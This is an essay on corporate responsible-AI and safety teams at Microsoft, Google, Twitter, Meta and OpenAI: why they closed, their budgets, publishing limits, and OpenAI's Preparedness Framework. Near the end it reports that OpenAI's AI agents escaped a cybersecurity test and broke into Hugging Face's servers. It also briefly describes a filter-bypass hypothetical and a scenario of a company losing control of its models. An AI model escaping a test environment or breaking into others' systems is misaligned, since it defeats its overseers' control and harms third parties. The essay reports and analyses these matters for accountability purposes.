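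These totals show that the function has survived and grown, but they are much weaker evidence of its influence. Microsoft says the programme provides oversight and guidance, but this does not explain what happens when a product group disagrees with the advice. At least one earlier decision suggests that the rules constrained products. In June 2022, when Microsoft published a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, it also announced that it would withdraw face-analysis features that were supposed to detect people's emotions.

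The office has since taken on work similar to the closed team's job of making rules where there were none. In 2025 it started an Emerging Technologies programme to advise teams on new capabilities, such as AI systems that remember their users, before Microsoft has a formal policy on them.

The worry about imitating living artists is harder to trace. Bing Image Creator now uses a model that Microsoft built, and Microsoft lists violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks its developers identified in that model. The list doesn't include imitation of living artists, though Microsoft may deal with it elsewhere, for example through its copyright policies.

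### Google and Twitter

Google's Ethical AI team was a research group that mainly produced papers. In 2020 its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with two linguists at the University of Washington. They argued that ever larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text, and produced fluent sentences without understanding them. Google was building such models for its own products.

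Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. In December 2020 Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that it fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work and had reached reviewers one day before its deadline instead of two weeks before. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. She had been searching her old messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google accused her of moving confidential files outside the company.

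Google's stated reasons were procedural, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have been as strict with a paper that praised large models. The team had no authority to block Google's products, and its own papers needed Google's approval. That arrangement works while researchers criticise technology in general or a competitor's product, but fails when they criticise something their employer is about to depend on.

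The unit continued after both leaders left. Google put its responsible-AI research under another executive, Marian Croak, and in May 2021 said it planned to double its AI ethics research staff to 200. But several other senior people left, and Platformer judged that the affair had diminished Google's credibility on the subject. Gebru founded an independent research institute and Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face, so some of the work moved outside Google.

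Twitter let its machine-learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, publicly criticise the company's own products, which few companies have done. In 2021 the team published tests showing that Twitter's photo-cropping software somewhat favoured women over men and white people over Black people. Users had complained about the cropping the year before, and Twitter largely stopped using it. The team also published evidence that Twitter's ranking of posts amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries it studied.

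Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and immediately dismissed the chief executive. About a week later, Twitter laid off around half its employees, including almost the entire ethics team. The new owner may never have considered the team's work, since such a large, quick cut leaves little time to assess individual teams. A change of owner can within days remove a team's sponsor, budget and the company's reasons for having it, although new owners at the sportswear chain Mabodia gradually weakened foresight over years.

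In March 2023 Twitter published part of the code that ranked posts, which continued the transparency work in a limited way. Code alone doesn't show whom a system favours, because that also depends on the data and on how people use it. Chowdhury co-founded a nonprofit that runs public contests to find flaws in AI systems, similar to a contest her team had held at Twitter.

### Meta's teams and its automated reviews

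Meta dissolved two such teams within 15 months. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set up the first, Responsible Innovation, in 2018 to identify potential harm to society from the company's products. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that the closure came soon after Meta announced its first fall in revenue since going public, in a year when its shares had lost more than half their value. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and would find other jobs for most, though not necessarily all, of its members.

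The second was the Responsible AI team, which Meta split up in November 2023. Most members went to the generative AI group and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), and they were to keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company. Meta had dissolved the first team when business was bad, but it dispersed the second because it wanted more people working on what it saw as an opportunity. The savings could not have mattered much in either case, since Meta employed more than 80,000 people in 2022.

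Meta's risk assessors had an authority that the other two groups apparently lacked, because product teams could not release an update to billions of users without their approval. The assessors reviewed new features for threats to privacy, harm to minors, and the spread of false or toxic content. Current and former employees said that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the privacy part of these reviews.

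Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, used internal documents to describe a new process that would automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system instantly returns a decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met the requirements before it launches. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team asks for more feedback.

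Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the system's results. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

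There is also a reasonable case for automating reviews. Katie Harbath, a former public policy employee at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people checked the systems. Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts used to spend hours filling in forms. A tired reviewer can approve a project without proper scrutiny as easily as software can. Meta's system also works while engineers are still writing code, which addresses a common complaint that reviews come too late.

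Which projects make up the 10% that people still review matters more than the 90% figure. If Meta conducted 20,000 reviews a year and automated 90%, people would still examine 2,000, which could be enough if those included nearly all the dangerous projects. But the sorting relies on answers from the people who want to launch, and on their judgement of when to ask for help. Protti says the new process finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but he gives no error rates for either process.

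In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. In the same week it dismissed 600 people who built AI in its Superintelligence Labs (Shibu, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, 2025), so the cut to the risk organisation doesn't show that Meta had singled out its critics. Protti told staff that automated reviews had produced more accurate and reliable results, and by March 2026 was describing manual reviews as the fallback.

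Meta still assesses its products for risk, so the function has survived, and it may cover more projects than before. But for most launches, decisions about risk have passed from assessors to a system and the product team that answers its questions. The European Union is a partial exception, because Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of product and data decisions for the EU.

Microsoft has moved partly in the same direction. Its employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software assigns the requirements the product must meet. Microsoft says it added quality checks to make sure the results fit the product. With 2,500 generative AI reviews a year, either company probably could not have a specialist study every case in depth.

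### Launch dates, missing measures and personal risk

Public accounts of these teams mostly cover their last weeks, and interviews with people who do the work give a better idea of what happens before that. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues, including Chowdhury before she joined Twitter, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several cases a firm set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models it was about to deploy.

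The most common incentives for a firm to act were alarming media coverage and journalists' shrinking tolerance for such problems. Some interviewees learned to use this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. Similarly, Twitter tested its cropping software after users had complained. A team whose influence depends on scandals benefits when things go wrong and may lose influence after a few quiet years.

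Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on AI ethics. Many said their main problem was a lack of support from leadership. Pressure to launch products was one of three major barriers to their work, along with frequent reorganisations and a lack of measures. Product managers decided how engineers spent their time, and executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Sam, a former employee (interviewees' names are pseudonyms), said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams would tell her they had no time because they had to launch. Morgan, another former employee, said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch.

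Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when changes were most expensive. Suggestions made at the design stage caused less conflict and could alter a product's direction. Some problems had no technical fix because the right answer was not to use AI for that feature, and few teams welcome that advice just before launch.

Ethics staff also struggled to show results. Most of those whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they had no measure that captured the effect of their work, and many had to translate it into revenue, clicks or new users. Some thought a misleading measure was worse than none. Dave, who worked on user safety and spoke to Ali and colleagues, took the opposite view. Early in his career, someone had told him that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main targets. Such a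 target might draw attention to fairness, but a badly chosen one could lead the whole company to focus on making one number look good.

The people who raised concerns bore much of the risk themselves. Colleagues earned promotion by launching products and improving the company's main metrics, so an ethics worker who slowed a launch could harm other people's careers as well as their own. Dave had started the ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to be the person who would have to expose a problem around the time of a launch, with no protection if he did. Many interviewees cited Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of the danger, especially for people from marginalised groups, and the dispute had evidently made staff at other companies more careful.

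### What reorganisations do to a network

Without formal power, ethics staff relied on personal relationships. Dave, an ethics worker, would find out who had the most influence in a product team, then make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. These relationships take months to build, and a reorganisation can undo them in a day. Suppose an ethics worker has ten useful contacts, and each reorganisation moves 40% of them to unrelated work. After three reorganisations, she has about two left unless she has found others.

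Companies rarely reorganise to weaken an ethics team. Ali and colleagues connect the habit of reorganising to Agile development, a way of making software in small steps and changing direction often. James, the intern who had three bosses in three months, thought managers experimented with the organisation chart as they did with the website, keeping any change that slightly improved the numbers. He also lost access to earlier staff's knowledge, which might have saved him from repeating old projects.

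Formal procedures should survive a change of manager better than personal relationships do, because a required review still applies to the new manager. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment early in development and had a committee to examine sensitive uses, and they usually approved of these arrangements. Formal procedures may be another reason why Microsoft's office outlasted Ethics and Society. The office's rules applied whoever was in charge of a product, while Ethics and Society depended more on working alongside particular designers and engineers.

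These networks may also be smaller than ethics staff think. Ali and colleagues asked ten personal contacts who were product managers at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had. The sample is too small to generalize from, but product managers were the group that ethics staff most needed to reach.

### Studies up to 2026

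Much of this work has become more formal since those interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing was usually improvised, often by one enthusiast or after a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs, regular testing and better documentation, which some companies now count in performance reviews. In a rare follow-up in 2023, Vaast returned to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, and they reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

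Companies' priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe deadlines so tight that staff could check for bias only superficially. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies finding time for the work. Across the industry, responsible-AI teams and their work therefore seem more likely to survive than before, but without a matching gain in influence.

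The review's evidence is limited because a study that mentions low priority in passing counts as much as one that measures it, and because almost any specialist will say that their field deserves more money. Only two of the studies used controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and one of the researchers behind *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked at Google. These jobs may have improved their understanding of these firms or made them more cautious about criticising them.

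*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes governance and project meetings that researchers observed at one technology organisation in 2023. The researchers had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but they found that the more pressing problem was that staff felt little connection to these tools and resisted using them. Improving the tools wouldn't help much if engineers thought they didn't apply to their own models.

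Many ethics staff want formal authority instead of better tools. When Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, several groups recommended that everyone from individual employees to board members be able to veto an AI system, and that nobody be able to overrule the veto. Neither interview study examined a team with this power, so neither can show how it would work in practice. Meta's risk assessors had something close to a veto, because updates needed their approval, until Meta redesigned the process.

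## OpenAI's long-range teams, 2023 to 2026

The ethics teams at Microsoft, Google and Meta mostly worked on products their companies had released or were about to release. OpenAI has also employed people to prepare for AI that nobody has built yet. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

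| Team or post | Dates | Task | Head | Size | What happened to the staff and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI far smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | About 25 at the end | Moved to other research teams; several people left |
| AGI Readiness | Start unclear; closed October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Unclear | Economists went to the chief economist, others to various teams |
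| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promote the company's mission | Joshua Achiam | Six or seven | Moved to other teams |
| Chief futurist | February to July 2026 | Study how AI will change the world | Achiam | Two | Achiam left |
| Strategic Futures | Since July 2026 | Shape policy on advanced AI | Dean Ball | Small | Ball still led it in November 2026 |

### Superalignment and the computing pledge

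OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. Sutskever was an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, and Leike had led its existing alignment team, which worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leike tweeted that most of that team joined the new one (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). Superalignment was therefore largely an existing group with a more ambitious goal and a public promise of resources.

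OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Six people familiar with the team said it never received close to that much (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got a much smaller amount from the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

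One of the six said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units a year, or 80 over four years. It could also have meant 20 units in total, supplied either at 5 a year or at 1 a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. When the team closed after ten months, OpenAI would have owed it about 17 units under the first schedule, about 4 under the second and less than 1 under the third.

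A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That could fit a plan to deliver most of the computing power in the final year, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have told the team of any such plan. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total had doubled, the promised 20% would have become 10%.

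The team also lost its sponsor. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after that, and sources told him nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for it. Another source said the team had this trouble from the start, in which case losing Sutskever could have made the shortage worse but didn't cause it.

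Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was closing the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to grow with the stakes of each new model. But they wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That was a coherent reason to spend less on Superalignment, though it was hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had promised ten months earlier.

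Some of the team's work continued at OpenAI. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its wider research, and a former colleague later said that some of its members could continue similar projects elsewhere in the company. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, said that the company still had dedicated alignment and safety teams but that many other teams shared the work. Some of the expertise moved to competitors when Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own AI company.

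Superalignment couldn't get enough chips, even though it was a dedicated team with a famous leader and a public pledge. Yet critics of breaking up safety teams argue that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions, as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported.

### Researchers who wanted to publish

Leike complained about the resources his team received, but others who left objected to limits on what they could publish. Brundage spent six years at OpenAI as a policy researcher, head of policy research and finally senior adviser for AGI readiness. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving and that the AGI Readiness team was closing.

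He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. In his message to colleagues, he said he expected to have more impact in the nonprofit sector, where he could publish freely and be more independent. He thought it reasonable for a company to restrict some publications, and had helped write OpenAI's policies on this, but the constraints had become too much for him. He also said he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do.

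That last reason could mean that OpenAI had taken his advice or ignored it, or that he had run out of new things to say. He did not accuse anyone of ignoring his advice. He told colleagues that speaking up usually has milder consequences than people think, and said that OpenAI had offered to support his new work.

OpenAI distributed most of Brundage's AGI Readiness team among other groups, and he helped move some of the team's projects to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then setting up. The economic researchers, who had been part of AGI Readiness until recently, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist.

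Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after two years because he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial.

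Kokotajlo continued forecasting outside the company at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit he founded. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI companies automating their own research. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company loses control of its models. OpenAI would have had obvious reasons not to publish such a scenario under its own name, whatever its executives thought of the forecast.

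The economists who moved to Chatterji's group had the same kind of dispute a year later. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI could harm the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, including Tom Cunningham's in September 2025. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of WIRED's report. Cunningham wrote in a parting message that the team was caught between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Gizmodo reported that he had joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

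OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the research to cover AI's use, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's summary of the same article. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. These replies don't settle the dispute, because a larger team with a broader subject could still have trouble publishing unfavorable findings. A list of the papers the economists proposed and what happened to each would be better evidence. The accusation also has weaknesses, since WIRED's sources were anonymous and Cunningham declined to comment.

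Within about 18 months, three people in different kinds of research gave similar accounts of publishing at OpenAI. Publishing matters more for a long-range team than for a product team because a long-range team mostly produces reports and forecasts.

### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead Mission Alignment. The same day, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. OpenAI closed the team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Other accounts say there were six or seven.

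Reports differ on what the team did. Platformer says the team promoted OpenAI's mission. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by dev.ua, described a support unit that explained the mission to employees and the public, and said the whole company now did this work. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quoted OpenAI's material about making AI systems follow human intent and remain controllable. That material seems to describe the separate Alignment research team, which has a similar name, so readers could easily have thought that OpenAI had closed a technical safety team.

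Achiam gave yet another description of his work at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He said he had studied how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it, and which new risks might fall outside existing safety frameworks. All of these topics could serve OpenAI's mission, but it is unclear who in the company needed the results by a particular date. The German adhesives firm's venture unit had a similar weakness, because its leader and its managers disagreed about its purpose.

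Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation. Achiam didn't publicly object. He became "chief futurist", a post he called "novel and experimental", and worked with Jason Pruet, a physicist from the US national laboratories. Achiam said in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that the two would look for what might go wrong with AI as well as what might go right, share articles and research with the public, and consult experts. He hoped to publish an essay about every two weeks.

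Much of the audience for this work was outside OpenAI. Achiam introduced himself in the company's newsletter for readers in Washington, which also presented a paper he had written with colleagues about AI and international security. He said he would also take part in internal discussions and argue for the public interest. He could try to persuade people there, but he had no authority to block decisions.

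*OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, says that Achiam lost a right to review products before launch by taking the new job. If so, the change of job mattered far more than OpenAI suggested. But no other account says that he or Mission Alignment ever had such a right, and it would be an odd power for a support unit.

In early July 2026, Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month, after nearly nine years at OpenAI. 吕 reports that he gave no single reason, but said the whole world now knew about AI's potential, so he could also pursue the mission outside a leading AI company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* counted him among the executives who had left by August, as the company prepared to go public. The chief futurist post had existed for less than six months, and OpenAI had not named a successor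 when he announced his departure.

### Strategic Futures

By then OpenAI had another long-range team, Strategic Futures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, started as its head on 6 July. According to *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the team reports to Kwon and covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments. It works on both OpenAI's internal rules and its proposals for legislation.

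Kwon said in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that he wanted Ball to "pressure-test and shape our thinking". This work is useful to the company's lawyers and policy staff, who need positions on proposed laws, and to its executives, who need to know what governments may demand of them.

Ball also negotiated the freedom that earlier researchers had lacked. Nobody at OpenAI approves his newsletter, social media posts or forthcoming book in advance, and he can publicly disagree with the company, except where confidentiality or a lawsuit prevents it. He wrote that he would not have taken the job otherwise. But the arrangement covers Ball's own writing and doesn't necessarily let his staff publish a report that Kwon dislikes.

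In an October 2026 lecture, Ball criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published the lecture on its website the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. This is some evidence that he can speak freely, but an essay against something OpenAI was about to do, like the paper behind Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google, would be a harder test.

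### Pressure, churn or no user

Commercial pressure is one explanation for these closures, and it fits Superalignment best. The team needed chips that OpenAI could also use for products. Chips were the resource the company could least easily spare, and the benefit of the team's work was years away. In the week the team's leaders left, OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, after giving staff only nine days to test its safety, according to Fortune (2024).

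Saving money can't explain the end of Mission Alignment. OpenAI's video app, Sora, was losing an estimated $1 million a day in computing costs, according to *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI*. Even if each of Mission Alignment's seven members cost $1 million a year, the team would have cost about as much in a year as Sora lost in a week. If commercial pressure affected the smaller teams, it probably did so by taking up executives' attention and making them more cautious about what staff published.

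Ordinary churn is a serious alternative explanation for these closures. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, and a company growing that fast will reorganise often. It also closed groups that had nothing to do with safety. It announced OpenAI for Science, a research group, in October 2025 and folded it into other research teams about six months later. Fortune (2026) also lists departures from product and sales jobs, including a head of enterprise sales who left five months after returning to the company. Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months, which was not especially short by OpenAI's standards, though corporate venture units typically last three to four years.

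Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. The size of the loss and his remark that people were individually "giving up" suggest more than ordinary turnover, but he was by then a critic estimating from outside, and there is no comparable figure for the rest of the company. Early employees may also have been more likely to leave in 2024 whatever they worked on.

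OpenAI's handling of these exits suggests that churn doesn't fully explain why the teams ended. The company immediately replaced its chief revenue officer, who left in August 2026, but closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness when their leaders left. Mission Alignment also ended when its leader changed jobs. OpenAI evidently thought it had to keep sales running, but not these teams. It didn't treat only risk teams this way, since OpenAI for Science also ended when its head, Kevin Weil, left.

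That points to the third explanation, that nobody inside the company depended on these teams' work. A product manager could launch a model without a theory of how to control superintelligence or an essay on how AI would change diplomacy. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models fits this explanation, because such tests help staff decide whether to launch. Mission Alignment fits it even better, because if the whole company already shares a mission, no particular manager needs a team to promote it.

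Having a user doesn't guarantee a team will survive, though. Every major launch needed the kind of assessment the Preparedness team provided, yet OpenAI reportedly broke that team up too, which the company denies. Users can also limit what a team is able to say. The economists' users valued their research but, according to the critics, wanted evidence that helped the company.

OpenAI has also kept creating such teams, so it probably sees some use for them. But the kind of work has changed. Superalignment ran experiments on how to control future models, while Strategic Futures develops policy. The later teams needed far less computing power and produced work that OpenAI could use in public debate.

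Commercial pressure best explains why Superalignment ended, and the lack of a user for its work best explains why Mission Alignment did. The end of AGI Readiness is harder to judge, because Brundage gave his reasons for leaving but there is little public evidence of why OpenAI didn't replace him.

Researchers could test this with OpenAI's internal records, for example by comparing Superalignment's requests for computing power with those from long-term research unrelated to safety. If executives refused both about equally often while approving requests for products, the problem was commercial pressure on all long-term work. If they refused mainly Superalignment's requests, they probably doubted its research or its leaders.

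A complete list of OpenAI's teams, with opening and closing dates, would make it possible to test the churn explanation. If, for example, 60% of all its teams closed or merged within 17 months, independently of each other, there would be a 36% chance that both Superalignment and Mission Alignment would end that quickly. If only 20% did, the chance would be 4%. A real comparison would also have to include long-range teams that lasted.

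Evidence that a team had users would include decisions that cited its work and managers who asked for more of it after the team had gone. Outsiders can't see either, but if Ball leaves, they will be able to see whether OpenAI appoints another head of Strategic Futures. It did not appoint new heads for Superalignment or AGI Readiness.

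## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the merger of safety with research

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 and put Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge. OpenAI's rules required a risk rating before a powerful new model could launch, and Preparedness ran the tests behind that rating. The team therefore had a manager waiting for its results, unlike most of OpenAI's long-range teams.

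### From a test to a launch decision

In a study published in January 2024, the team tested whether GPT-4 would help someone create a biological threat. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students worked on parts of the task, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students' scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

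A product manager can do little with a result like this until somebody decides how large a difference is too large. OpenAI tried to set such limits in advance with its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. The framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The Preparedness team rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its worst rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

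Suppose a model is rated high risk in cybersecurity and medium in the other three categories. Engineers add a filter that blocks requests for attack code, the team tests again, and the cybersecurity rating falls to medium, so OpenAI may launch. If testers then find a wording that gets past the filter, the rating returns to high. OpenAI may keep training the model but can't release it, regardless of its ratings in the other categories.

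The Preparedness team passed its findings to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company, which made a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he chose, then made the decision, which the board could reverse. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could also delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Executives and the board, rather than the team, therefore controlled launches. But an executive who wanted to launch a model with a high risk rating had to break or rewrite a published rule, which is harder than ignoring internal advice.

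OpenAI did rewrite the rules in April 2025:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself |
| Ratings | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| To release a model | No rating above medium after safeguards | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
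| To keep developing it | No rating above high after safeguards | A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too |

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated a model again after adding safeguards, and the new rating determined whether the model could be released. In the second version, the rating covers only what the model can do, and executives then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. This leaves more room for argument, although the earlier ratings also involved judgement.

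OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even so, another company's release could now lead OpenAI to relax what it requires in response to the team's findings.

The team's leadership was less stable than its rules. OpenAI moved Mądry to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing day-to-day operations. Candela had left the post by April 2025, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have named a permanent successor for about ten months. In December 2025 it advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus shares, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

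The tests continued in the meantime because the framework had made Preparedness's work part of every major launch, whether or not the team had a head. In July 2025 OpenAI treated a model as High for biological and chemical risk for the first time, as a precaution, and added safeguards before launching it as ChatGPT agent. Mission Alignment, by contrast, ended when its leader changed jobs.

### July and August 2026

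On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was putting safety and research under one leader. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

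Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, days after that disclosure, and divided its work among existing teams. Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW called this job narrower and probably harder.

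On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some internal work with an unreleased model, Astra. Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in coding and hacking, and OpenAI said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Li's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), called this one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model for security reasons.

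By 18 August, OpenAI had gone further. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold, though smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also covered the pause.

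In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said only that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, and it cited the Hugging Face break-in as a separate reason for concern. A Critical rating was therefore not the reason OpenAI paused training. The distinction matters because, under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and its actual pauses were narrower than that.

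### Had OpenAI disbanded the team?

OpenAI rejected the newspaper's account on the same day it described the training pause. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

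The two accounts describe much the same arrangement. The three areas in OpenAI's reply are the same three its framework tracks, so each tracked risk still had someone in charge of it. But OpenAI did not name a head of Preparedness or say whether the team kept its own budget. Judging by the public evidence, the unit had probably ended, even if OpenAI still used the name. If Jain manages the three leaders as one team with its own budget, however, OpenAI is right that the team still exists.

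The evidence that the function survived is much better. OpenAI tested Astra in early August, after the reported break-up, and compared the results with the framework's thresholds.

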